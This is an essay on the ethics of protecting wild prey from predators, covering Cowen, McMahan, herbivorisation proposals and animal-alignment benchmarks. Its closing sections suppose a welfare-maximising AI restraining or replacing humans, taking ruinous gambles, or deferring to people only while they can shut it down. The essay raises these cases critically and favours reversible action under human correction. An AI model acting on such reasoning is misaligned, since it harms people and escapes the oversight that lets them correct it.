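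Ebert and Machan would rather give up animal rights, or adopt a libertarian version of them, than bring morality into the wild. On the libertarian version, people have a duty to help a victim only if they have some special tie to the victim, such as a parent's to a child. Milburn objects that a stranger who could easily save a child from a lion surely ought to. The libertarian version is also a weaker objection to Cowen than it might seem, because he wants to show that policing would be good, and it could be good even if nobody had a duty to do it.

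Unlike the killer, the tiger has to kill to live. The philosopher David Benatar discusses an innocent person who will be shot unless she kills someone else. Some people would excuse her, but a lion is continually in her position. Cowen mentions, only in passing, a case that offers an answer: a vampire locked in an inevitable struggle with human beings. People would stop the vampire even though it needs blood. So even if need excuses a killer, others don't have to let it go on killing.

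The analogy is weaker on how people would stop the killer. They may kill him only if nothing gentler would work, and once he is in custody they pay to keep him in a secure hospital. Gentler methods exist for some predators too. Milburn suggests that people could in principle feed stoats on scavenged carcasses, laboratory-grown meat or shellfish that cannot feel. These methods cost money, whereas selling hunting licences makes a profit. Cowen wants policing to be free, which favours hunting, but a rule of least force would allow killing only as a last resort.

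People kill an attacker to stop an attack, but a tiger hunter usually shoots a tiger that isn't attacking anything. Cowen suggests that a tiger's past killings predict future ones. That is true, but few people would accept the same reasoning as grounds for killing an insane man asleep in his bed.

A tiger kills perhaps fifty large animals a year, so if every life counts equally, shooting one tiger to save hundreds of deer looks easy to justify. The deer will die of something else, but so would an insane killer's human victims. The same reasoning applies to every tiger, however, because all healthy tigers kill, whereas insane killers are rare. Cowen recommends only modest steps, but for reasons of ecology and cost. The analogy with an insane killer gives no reason to stop after one tiger, and few people would accept it if it meant killing a whole class of innocent beings.

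Cowen also observes that even advocates of animal rights usually let sheep farmers shoot coyotes that keep killing their flocks, and asks why shooting a predator should stop being justified when nobody owns the prey. One answer is that the farmer put the sheep there and is responsible for them. But the farmer also created the conflict by putting them there, which makes the shooting harder to defend. Abbate (2015) argues that killing animals in self-defence or to defend others is morally troubling when human actions brought about the danger.

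None of these problems affects a decision not to reintroduce a predator. Leaving a wolf in Canada doesn't violate its rights, and an animal that is never born has no rights to violate. Cutting a subsidy for predators is nearly as easy to defend. If negative rights don't entitle a sheep to rescue from a wolf, they don't entitle a panther to a breeding programme either.

### Are wild animals entitled to run their own affairs?

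Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka give a political reason for leaving wild animals alone. In *Zoopolis* (2011) they argue that communities of wild animals are sovereign, as human nations are, and may live in ways that outsiders think mistaken. Sovereignty still allows some help, such as deflecting a meteor heading for a wilderness, halting a bacterium about to destroy an ecosystem, or freeing a stranded whale. But systematically ending predation would make wild animals permanently dependent on humans.

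The philosopher Oscar Horta replied that most wild animals would then be living in failed states. Milburn develops the point with an imaginary country of peaceful farmers and marauders who live by raiding them. The marauders eventually kill almost every farmer, though the country never runs out of farmers. Milburn argues that other nations would have to step in. Donaldson and Kymlicka say that predation is part of the setting in which animal communities exist, and that animals respond to it competently. Milburn answers that the farmers respond competently in the same sense, and doubts that stoats and rabbits belong to one nation.

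Donaldson and Kymlicka's argument about risk is better. Saving a child from an accident is good for the child, but removing every danger from children's lives would take away much of their freedom, and Donaldson and Kymlicka think the same is true of animals. Their argument is persuasive for a healthy adult deer, which usually escapes predators, but much less so for species in which nearly all the young die before they are old enough to use any freedom.

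Sovereignty counts strongly against hunting tigers for profit, but it does not clearly support the rangers at Yellowstone. If the park's elk belonged to a self-governing community, releasing wolves from another country was a large intervention in that community. Donaldson and Kymlicka could defend the release as repairing damage that people had done, but they would have to add that argument to the one from sovereignty.

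Martha Nussbaum started from each animal's chance to live a flourishing life of its own kind, and reached a conclusion closer to Cowen's. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she called for "the gradual supplanting of the natural by the just", though she also found the idea of benevolent human despotism over animals repugnant. She opposed bringing in wolves to control elk and thought that having hunters shoot the elk could be kinder.

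In a later essay in The New York Review of Books, Nussbaum argues that no truly wild places remain. Governments run Africa's reserves, fight poachers and spray against tsetse flies, so people can only choose between kinds of stewardship. She thinks a steward who watched animals starve would be callous. She also denies that antelopes exist to be food, since they seek to live antelope lives undisturbed.

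Even so, she recommends little action against predators for now. Large-scale interference would probably cause a disaster or turn reserves into zoos with separate enclosures, and she rejects a proposal to engineer predation out of existence. She would protect the weakest member of a litter where people can, and look for substitutes for hunting, such as the weighted ball some zoos give their tigers. She would also stop reserves from charging tourists to watch kills. At a reserve in Botswana, she watched tourists get up at four in the morning to see wild dogs tear an antelope apart. She is agnostic about whether people should preserve the dogs, which are highly endangered, and suspects the main motive for doing so is money from tourists.

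Nussbaum's claim about human control is a problem for Milburn. If people manage every reserve, someone may be responsible for most of the killing in them, and Milburn's exception could then cover most cases. But responsibility comes in degrees, as Milburn says. A warden who keeps out poachers is much less responsible for a gazelle's death than one who brings in the lion that kills it.

### Is wildness valuable in itself?

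Holists, who care most about nature as a whole, may think this attention to single animals is misplaced. Cowen replies that holism only changes the standard for policing nature. A holist might want nature to be kinder, more balanced or more complex, and each aim could justify some interference. Cowen adds that small measures leave the larger pattern intact.

Cowen also points out that people already help individual wild animals. They have fitted a sandhill crane with artificial limbs, given a golden eagle a cornea transplant, and spent $200,000 on artificial flippers for a sea turtle after a shark attack. He sees no objection in holism to also protecting animals from carnivores, if the protection is cheap and modest enough. He concludes that holism by itself neither supports nor rules out policing.

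In his course notes, *Tyler Cowen, Policing Nature, Env. Ethics (2003)*, Ned Hettinger identifies a holistic value missing from Cowen's list. Nature may be valuable partly because people do not control it, and policing directly reduces that naturalness or wildness. Cowen had anticipated a similar argument, writing that a holism under which people should never interfere between animals just restates the conclusion that they should not police nature.

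Cowen's answer succeeds against a rule that applies only to predators, but Hettinger's value is more general. If a place is better for being less under human control, that also explains why someone might object to floodlighting a canyon or prefer an old forest to an exact replica. People can hold this view before they have thought about wolves, so it is a real reason against policing.

How strongly wildness counts against protecting prey depends on the policy. Hunting tigers to manage their prey brings nature further under human control, but declining to breed panthers does not, because the breeding programme is itself a form of control. A defender of the programme could say that people made the panthers scarce, and that some management now will make Florida wilder later. But then wildness has to be weighed like any other good, and the animals' suffering has to be weighed against it.

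Holmes Rolston, a philosopher whom Hettinger largely follows, argues that predation is good in itself. It shaped both predators and prey. The pronghorn, an American antelope, probably evolved much of its speed to escape a cheetah that is now extinct. Rolston thinks nobody can consistently value such a creature while rejecting the process that made it. He compares this to valuing the culture of the Plains tribes while rejecting their buffalo hunts. Hettinger, as quoted by Everett, holds that respecting nature means respecting "the ways in which nature trades values", including painful killings.

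Everett answers that people can value a process for what it contributed without valuing everything about it. Raterman (2008), in *An Environmentalist’s Lament on Predation*, gives the example of a woman who comes through years of drug addiction wiser and stronger. Her friends can admire the person she became and still wish she had become that person without the addiction. Rolston could reply that the pronghorn's speed might fade over many generations without predators, whereas the woman keeps her wisdom. That is a reason to want some predators somewhere, but only a weak reason to want more of them in a particular park.

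Both replies are compatible with regretting what predators do. Everett regrets the pain but thinks predation may still be good overall, because of what it adds to evolution and ecosystems. The world would also be better without its latest hurricane, and saying so shows no contempt for nature. Raterman goes further and regrets predation itself, wishing that lions were herbivores while admiring much else about them.

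Raterman denies that this regret commits anyone to stopping predators. A parent may privately regret an adult son's engagement but not interfere, out of respect for his autonomy, and people may owe nature a similar respect. Raterman accepts Cowen's point that interference sometimes has few drawbacks, but thinks its usual drawbacks justify a general reluctance.

The logical point is right, but the comparison is weak. The son chooses his own risks, but the gazelle has not agreed to be eaten, and it is unclear why nature's autonomy should matter more than the gazelle's. Respect for autonomy is also a reason not to interfere, and a government interferes when it pays to breed or release carnivores. Anyone who regrets predation as much as Raterman does would need another reason, such as saving a species, to help pay for more of it.

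## What follows when intervention becomes cheap, and what a powerful AI should do

In the introduction to *Policing Nature*, Cowen writes that caring about individual animals leads people to interfere with nature "whenever the costs of doing so are sufficiently low". This condition puts no upper limit on the interference. His proposals are modest mainly because of cost and ecological risk, and technology could reduce both. He mentions one other limit, that full-scale policing would drive many species extinct, but leaves open whether that would be wrong.

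Suppose, using invented numbers, that a region has 100 predators and removing the *n*th one is worth 10 − *n*/10. The value falls because each removal leaves the prey a little more crowded. If the expense and ecological risk of each removal total 9, it makes sense to remove 10 predators. If better methods and knowledge reduce that total to 1, the same reasoning supports removing 90.

### Letting carnivorous species die out

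The philosopher Jeff McMahan argued for ending predation in *The Meat Eaters*, a 2010 New York Times essay that he later expanded into a book chapter, *The Moral Problem of Predation*. The chapter describes two ways to do it. People could sterilise carnivores so that their species gradually disappear, or alter their genes so that their descendants eat plants, though nobody can make that genetic change yet.

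McMahan claims only that people have a moral reason to end predation, which other reasons may outweigh, and he limits the claim to prey that can suffer and have lives worth living. He accepts that prey without predators might multiply and starve, and considers this a strong objection to almost any attempt today. But he expects science to overcome it, probably with chemical contraceptives for the prey. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and he was soon proved wrong. His mistake shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong about ecosystems. McMahan concludes that if people would have reason to end predation once they could do it safely, they have reason now to develop the means.

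Some decisions have to be made before the technology exists. Only a few hundred Siberian tigers remain, and McMahan thinks their disappearance would hardly affect the region's ecology because they have been rare for so long. Restoring them to their old range would mean more killing for as long as they lived there. He therefore thinks there is reason to let them die out, unless other predators would take their place.

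His other case is an island in Lake Superior where inbreeding was killing off the wolves. Wolves from the mainland used to cross on winter ice, which now rarely forms. Ecologists wanted to bring in new wolves to control the moose. McMahan accepted that the moose might otherwise starve, but thought it would be better to limit their numbers with contraceptives once that was possible. The National Park Service moved 19 wolves to the island in 2018 and 2019.

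McMahan agrees that something of value is lost when a species dies out, even if nobody is worse off. To show that other things can matter more, he imagines a rare, ugly carnivore that eats only the people of one remote district. Few would ask those people to tolerate it for the sake of the species. He argues that if human suffering can outweigh the value of a species, so can animal suffering, because suffering is bad whoever experiences it. He also thinks new species can make up for lost ones, because otherwise the world would have become worse with every extinction since animals first appeared.

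McMahan's example shows that a species has limited value, but it doesn't show that the tiger species is worth less than the suffering it causes. He made his carnivore ugly and ecologically useless, which removes most of what people value in tigers.

Most comments on the 2010 essay were hostile. The ecologist Paul Falkowski objected that pain and suffering are not ecological issues. McMahan agreed, but replied that no moral issue is an ecological issue. Ecologists can predict what will happen if wolves disappear, but they cannot determine from their science whether it would be good. A more sympathetic reply on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre argued that reducing the suffering people inflict on animals was more urgent and realistic.

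### An essay that many readers took for satire

In 2015, after an American hunter killed Cecil, a well-known lion, the philosophers Amanda and William MacAskill published *To truly end animal suffering* on the news site Quartz. According to the full title, the most ethical choice is to kill wild predators. They argued that this would save the zebras and buffalo the predators would have eaten, and that a lion's life is no more important than its prey's. As a gentler option, they suggested taking predators out of the wild and giving them good lives without hunting.

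Many readers could not tell whether the MacAskills were serious. The biologist PZ Myers attacked their essay in *I am horrified at what goes on in philosophy departments, personally* (2015). After one of them replied to him, he reported that the essay was not satire. Some of his readers still thought the MacAskills were only showing where animal activists' premises lead.

Science News' *Why we need predators* answered that prey would die of disease or starvation instead. It also described how rays multiplied after large sharks declined in the northwest Atlantic, and ate so many bay scallops that a century-old fishery collapsed. Other researchers have since disputed that the loss of sharks was to blame. This is a good objection to shooting predators now, but McMahan hopes contraceptives will eventually answer it.

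William MacAskill sounded more cautious by 2022. In his interview on Conversations with Tyler, he took seriously the worry that stopping predators would make things worse, and he wanted more research first.

### Turning predators into plant-eaters

The philosopher David Pearce wants to keep predators but change what they eat. In HedWeb's *Reprogramming Predators*, he claims a world without suffering is technically feasible. He would use contraception across species, tiny robots in the oceans, genetic changes to all vertebrates, and enough computing power to manage the global ecosystem.

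Pearce is also a co-author of the most detailed proposal. Bruers, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Nature without Suffering*, call it herbivorisation. People would alter the offspring of predators over many generations, until the animals neither needed nor wanted to kill. The authors compare this with five other methods:

| Method | Main objections from Bruers and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Kill predators painlessly | They lose lives that may be good, their species disappear, and people may be unable to bring them back |
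| Sterilise predators | Their species still disappear |
| Separate predators from prey | Fences and meat substitutes are expensive, and animals can't move freely |
| Give predators robot prey filled with cultured meat | Someone has to maintain the robots forever |
| Make prey insensitive to pain | Pain helps animals to avoid injury |

Bruers and colleagues argue that herbivorisation (turning carnivores into herbivores) is possible because it has already happened in nature. Giant pandas and kinkajous had carnivorous ancestors. Scientists have also bred voles to be more predatory, which suggests that people can change an animal's diet deliberately. Bruers and colleagues suggest using gene editing, selective breeding, gene drives (altered genes that spread unusually fast through a population) and perhaps new AI systems.

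These examples are weak evidence that people could turn a lion into a plant-eater. Pandas had millions of years to change, and a lion would need different teeth, jaws, guts and appetites that all worked together.

Herbivorisation partly avoids McMahan's problem with extinction, since the predators' descendants survive. Conservationists might still feel that plant-eating tigers are a poor substitute for the predators they replace.

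Prey numbers are a bigger problem. Bruers and colleagues point out that elephants and pandas have few predators and generally don't overrun their habitats, and they propose fertility control for species that would. But these animals breed slowly, unlike the frog in the earlier example. If nothing ate the frog's eggs or tadpoles, managers would have to prevent about 99.9% of births to stop the population growing, or let the young die in other ways. For small animals, ending predation would mean redesigning how the prey reproduce as well as what the predators eat.

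This also weakens the authors' objection that robot prey would stop working if civilisation collapsed. Their own plan relies on fertility control and on people watching for species that start eating meat again, and the contraceptives might also run out after a collapse. They acknowledge that the ecological evidence is too preliminary for strong conclusions.

### Can the argument stop at the margin?

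In *Should the Lion Eat Straw Like the Ox?* (2016), the philosopher Jozef Keulartz posed a dilemma for such plans: people must either accept nature as a managed zoo or stop calling predation an evil to be eradicated.

A third position, at least for now, is that predation is bad but people should leave most of it alone, because ending it would cost too much or might go wrong. This is roughly Cowen's view. If management became cheap and reliable, anyone who still wanted to avoid turning nature into a zoo would have to argue that wildness, or the animals' independence, matters more than the suffering.

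Cowen later came to doubt that utilitarian reasoning can be applied to very large questions, which is another reason to stop. In his 2023 interview with Singer on Conversations with Tyler, he agreed that people should treat animals much better at the margin. But he thought nobody could say whether it would have been better if humans had never settled the New World, which would have left more of its intelligent mammals alive.

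William MacAskill had already objected to this idea in the 2022 Conversations with Tyler interview. If the reasoning works for one life against ten, he asked, does it fail at a thousand lives, or at a million? Nothing seems to change in kind as the number grows.

Small changes also add up. A government could remove one wolf pack every year, with a good marginal argument each time, and end up with no wolves. To prevent this, it could place a higher value on each remaining pack as the number of packs falls. But then it needs some idea of how many wolves there should be, which is the kind of large question Cowen wanted to avoid.

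### What AI developers have said about animals

A powerful AI could make intervention much cheaper. If people also let it decide which interventions to make, its values would matter as much as its abilities.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI developers must explicitly weigh human prosperity against the flourishing of other animals. It warns that, without careful calibration, a model's values will default to the preferences that are easiest to read or have the most economic power behind them. The warning is mostly about disadvantaged people, but it applies even more to animals such as voles, which have no money and cannot report their preferences.

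General principles may not help much with predators. The values listed in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) include respecting the wellbeing of sentient animals and protecting the health of ecosystems. A model could cite the first to oppose releasing wolves and the second to support it. Anthropic asks its Claude models, in a constitution published in January 2026, to respect what they inherit and cannot replace, including in the natural world, and not to remake it casually. This is a reason to be cautious about eliminating predators, though it doesn't rule out doing so after careful thought.

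Researchers have also begun to test how models reason about animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, introduced ANIMA, 26 questions on topics including farming, wildlife management and fictional species. A model that refuses to discuss animals scores poorly. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) uses a version with two answers to each prompt. The answer labelled "aligned" reaches a pro-animal conclusion, while the other acknowledges the animals' interests but may accept a trade-off or defer to the status quo.

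This works well enough for factory farming but less well for predation, where both sides are animals and it isn't obvious which answer favours animals. A model that accepts a trade-off between wolves and elk may be reasoning correctly.

Another test, SpeciesismBench, measures how models respond to claims that discriminate against animals. According to *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026), leading models recognised such claims but rarely condemned them. That paper's own test examines what models do when they can act using tools, and *HarvestBench* (2026) examines whether AI agents will give something up to avoid killing animals. A model could do well on these last two tests and still have no settled view about whether to stop a wolf from killing its prey.

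### Maximising welfare, and the happier aliens

A powerful AI told to maximise the welfare of all sentient beings would have reason to end predation as soon as it could do so safely. If most wild lives contain more suffering than happiness, it would also have reason to remove much of wild nature. MacAskill told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that this was "a possible implication", though very unlikely to be the best thing people could do.

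The result also depends on what counts as welfare. If only pleasant and painful experiences count, MacAskill finds it unclear whether wild animals have good lives. If welfare means getting what you want, their lives look much better, because animals generally want to keep living. Two AIs that define welfare differently might therefore make opposite decisions about whether to intervene in the same forest.

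An AI that maximises expected welfare might also take extreme risks. Cowen offered MacAskill a bet, played 200 times, with a 90% chance of doubling the world and a 10% chance of destroying it. Each round raises the expected value by 80%, so a strict maximiser would keep playing, even though the world's chance of surviving all 200 rounds is less than one in a billion.

Cowen put a different problem to Singer in the 2023 Conversations with Tyler interview. Suppose aliens come to Earth who might do away with humans, and they would be happier here than humans are. Cowen would side with the humans, and he said he didn't think he knew any utilitarian who would fight for the aliens. "Okay, you've just met one," Singer replied. Singer first imagined wise aliens who gave full weight to human interests. When Cowen said they might not be wise, only happier, Singer still chose the aliens, because he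 felt no special loyalty to his species. He would be unsure only if human and alien happiness could not be compared.

If a welfare-maximising AI takes the place of the aliens, humans are in the same position as Cowen's tigers. Cowen objected to the eagle because it kills so many animals, but people kill far more, and Singer thinks the suffering in factory farms far exceeds any benefit to humans. An AI that applied Cowen's reasoning to every species might therefore restrain humans before it restrained eagles. It might only close the farms, but it would have no reason to keep humans around if other beings could use the planet to produce more welfare.

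Cowen avoids this conclusion by favouring humans. But if loyalty to humanity can justify turning down a happier world, a similar loyalty to wild nature is harder to dismiss. In 2022, MacAskill suggested a compromise that gives some weight to both the impartial view and the view that favours humans, so he would favour humans somewhat, but not by 10,000 to 1. This seems a safer starting point for an AI than Singer's answer, although nobody knows how much extra weight humans should get.

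### Leaving nature alone, following people's wishes, or waiting

Developers could instead tell the AI to leave wild nature alone. It would not remove predators, but it would not breed panthers or release wolves either. The main weakness is that enormous suffering would continue even if the AI could safely prevent it. The instruction is also hard to follow, because an AI that helps people farm, build and produce energy will change which animals live where, whether or not anyone asks it to manage them.

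An AI that followed current human preferences would probably protect tigers and panthers, keep some predators away from livestock, and do little else about wild animal suffering. But those preferences change. In the early twentieth century, the American government was still exterminating Yellowstone's wolves. An AI that had permanently adopted the preferences of 1920 would have kept the wolves out, and one that permanently adopted today's could make a mistake that people would later want to correct.

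What is good for humans may not be good for animals. Singer told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that he had long expected countries to become more humane after going through a stage of factory farming. He had become less confident because treatment of animals had improved relatively little in the 48 years since his book *Animal Liberation*. If people become richer without becoming kinder to animals, an AI that gives them what they want might make animals worse off.

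The remaining possibility is for the AI to keep options open and defer to human deliberation. Suppose ending predation in some region has a 60% chance of making things better by 10 units per decade and a 40% chance of making them worse by the same amount. If the AI acts immediately and can't reverse the change, the expected gain over a century is 20 units. If it waits a decade, learns whether the change would help, and acts only if it would, the expected gain is 54. If it can act immediately and reverse a bad result after a decade with no further loss, the expected gain is 56.

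Waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime. If they know no more after the decade, waiting reduces the expected gain from 20 to 18. Animals also keep dying while people deliberate, and they have no vote. People may be comfortable enough with the present arrangement that they never decide.

An AI's deference to people also has to be more than a tactic. Cowen asked Singer how he would program a driverless car if the public would reject one that followed utilitarian rules. Singer said he would aim for the best consequences that the government and manufacturer would allow. That works for a car because the government can ban it. But an AI that deferred to people only because they could shut it down might stop deferring once they couldn't.

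Even so, keeping options open is probably the best of these aims, because people could still correct mistakes. For predation, this would mean preventing extinctions, postponing reintroductions, and trying small, reversible interventions such as contraception for the moose on a single island. People would also need to agree in advance on what evidence would justify doing more, so that deliberation doesn't become an excuse for never acting.
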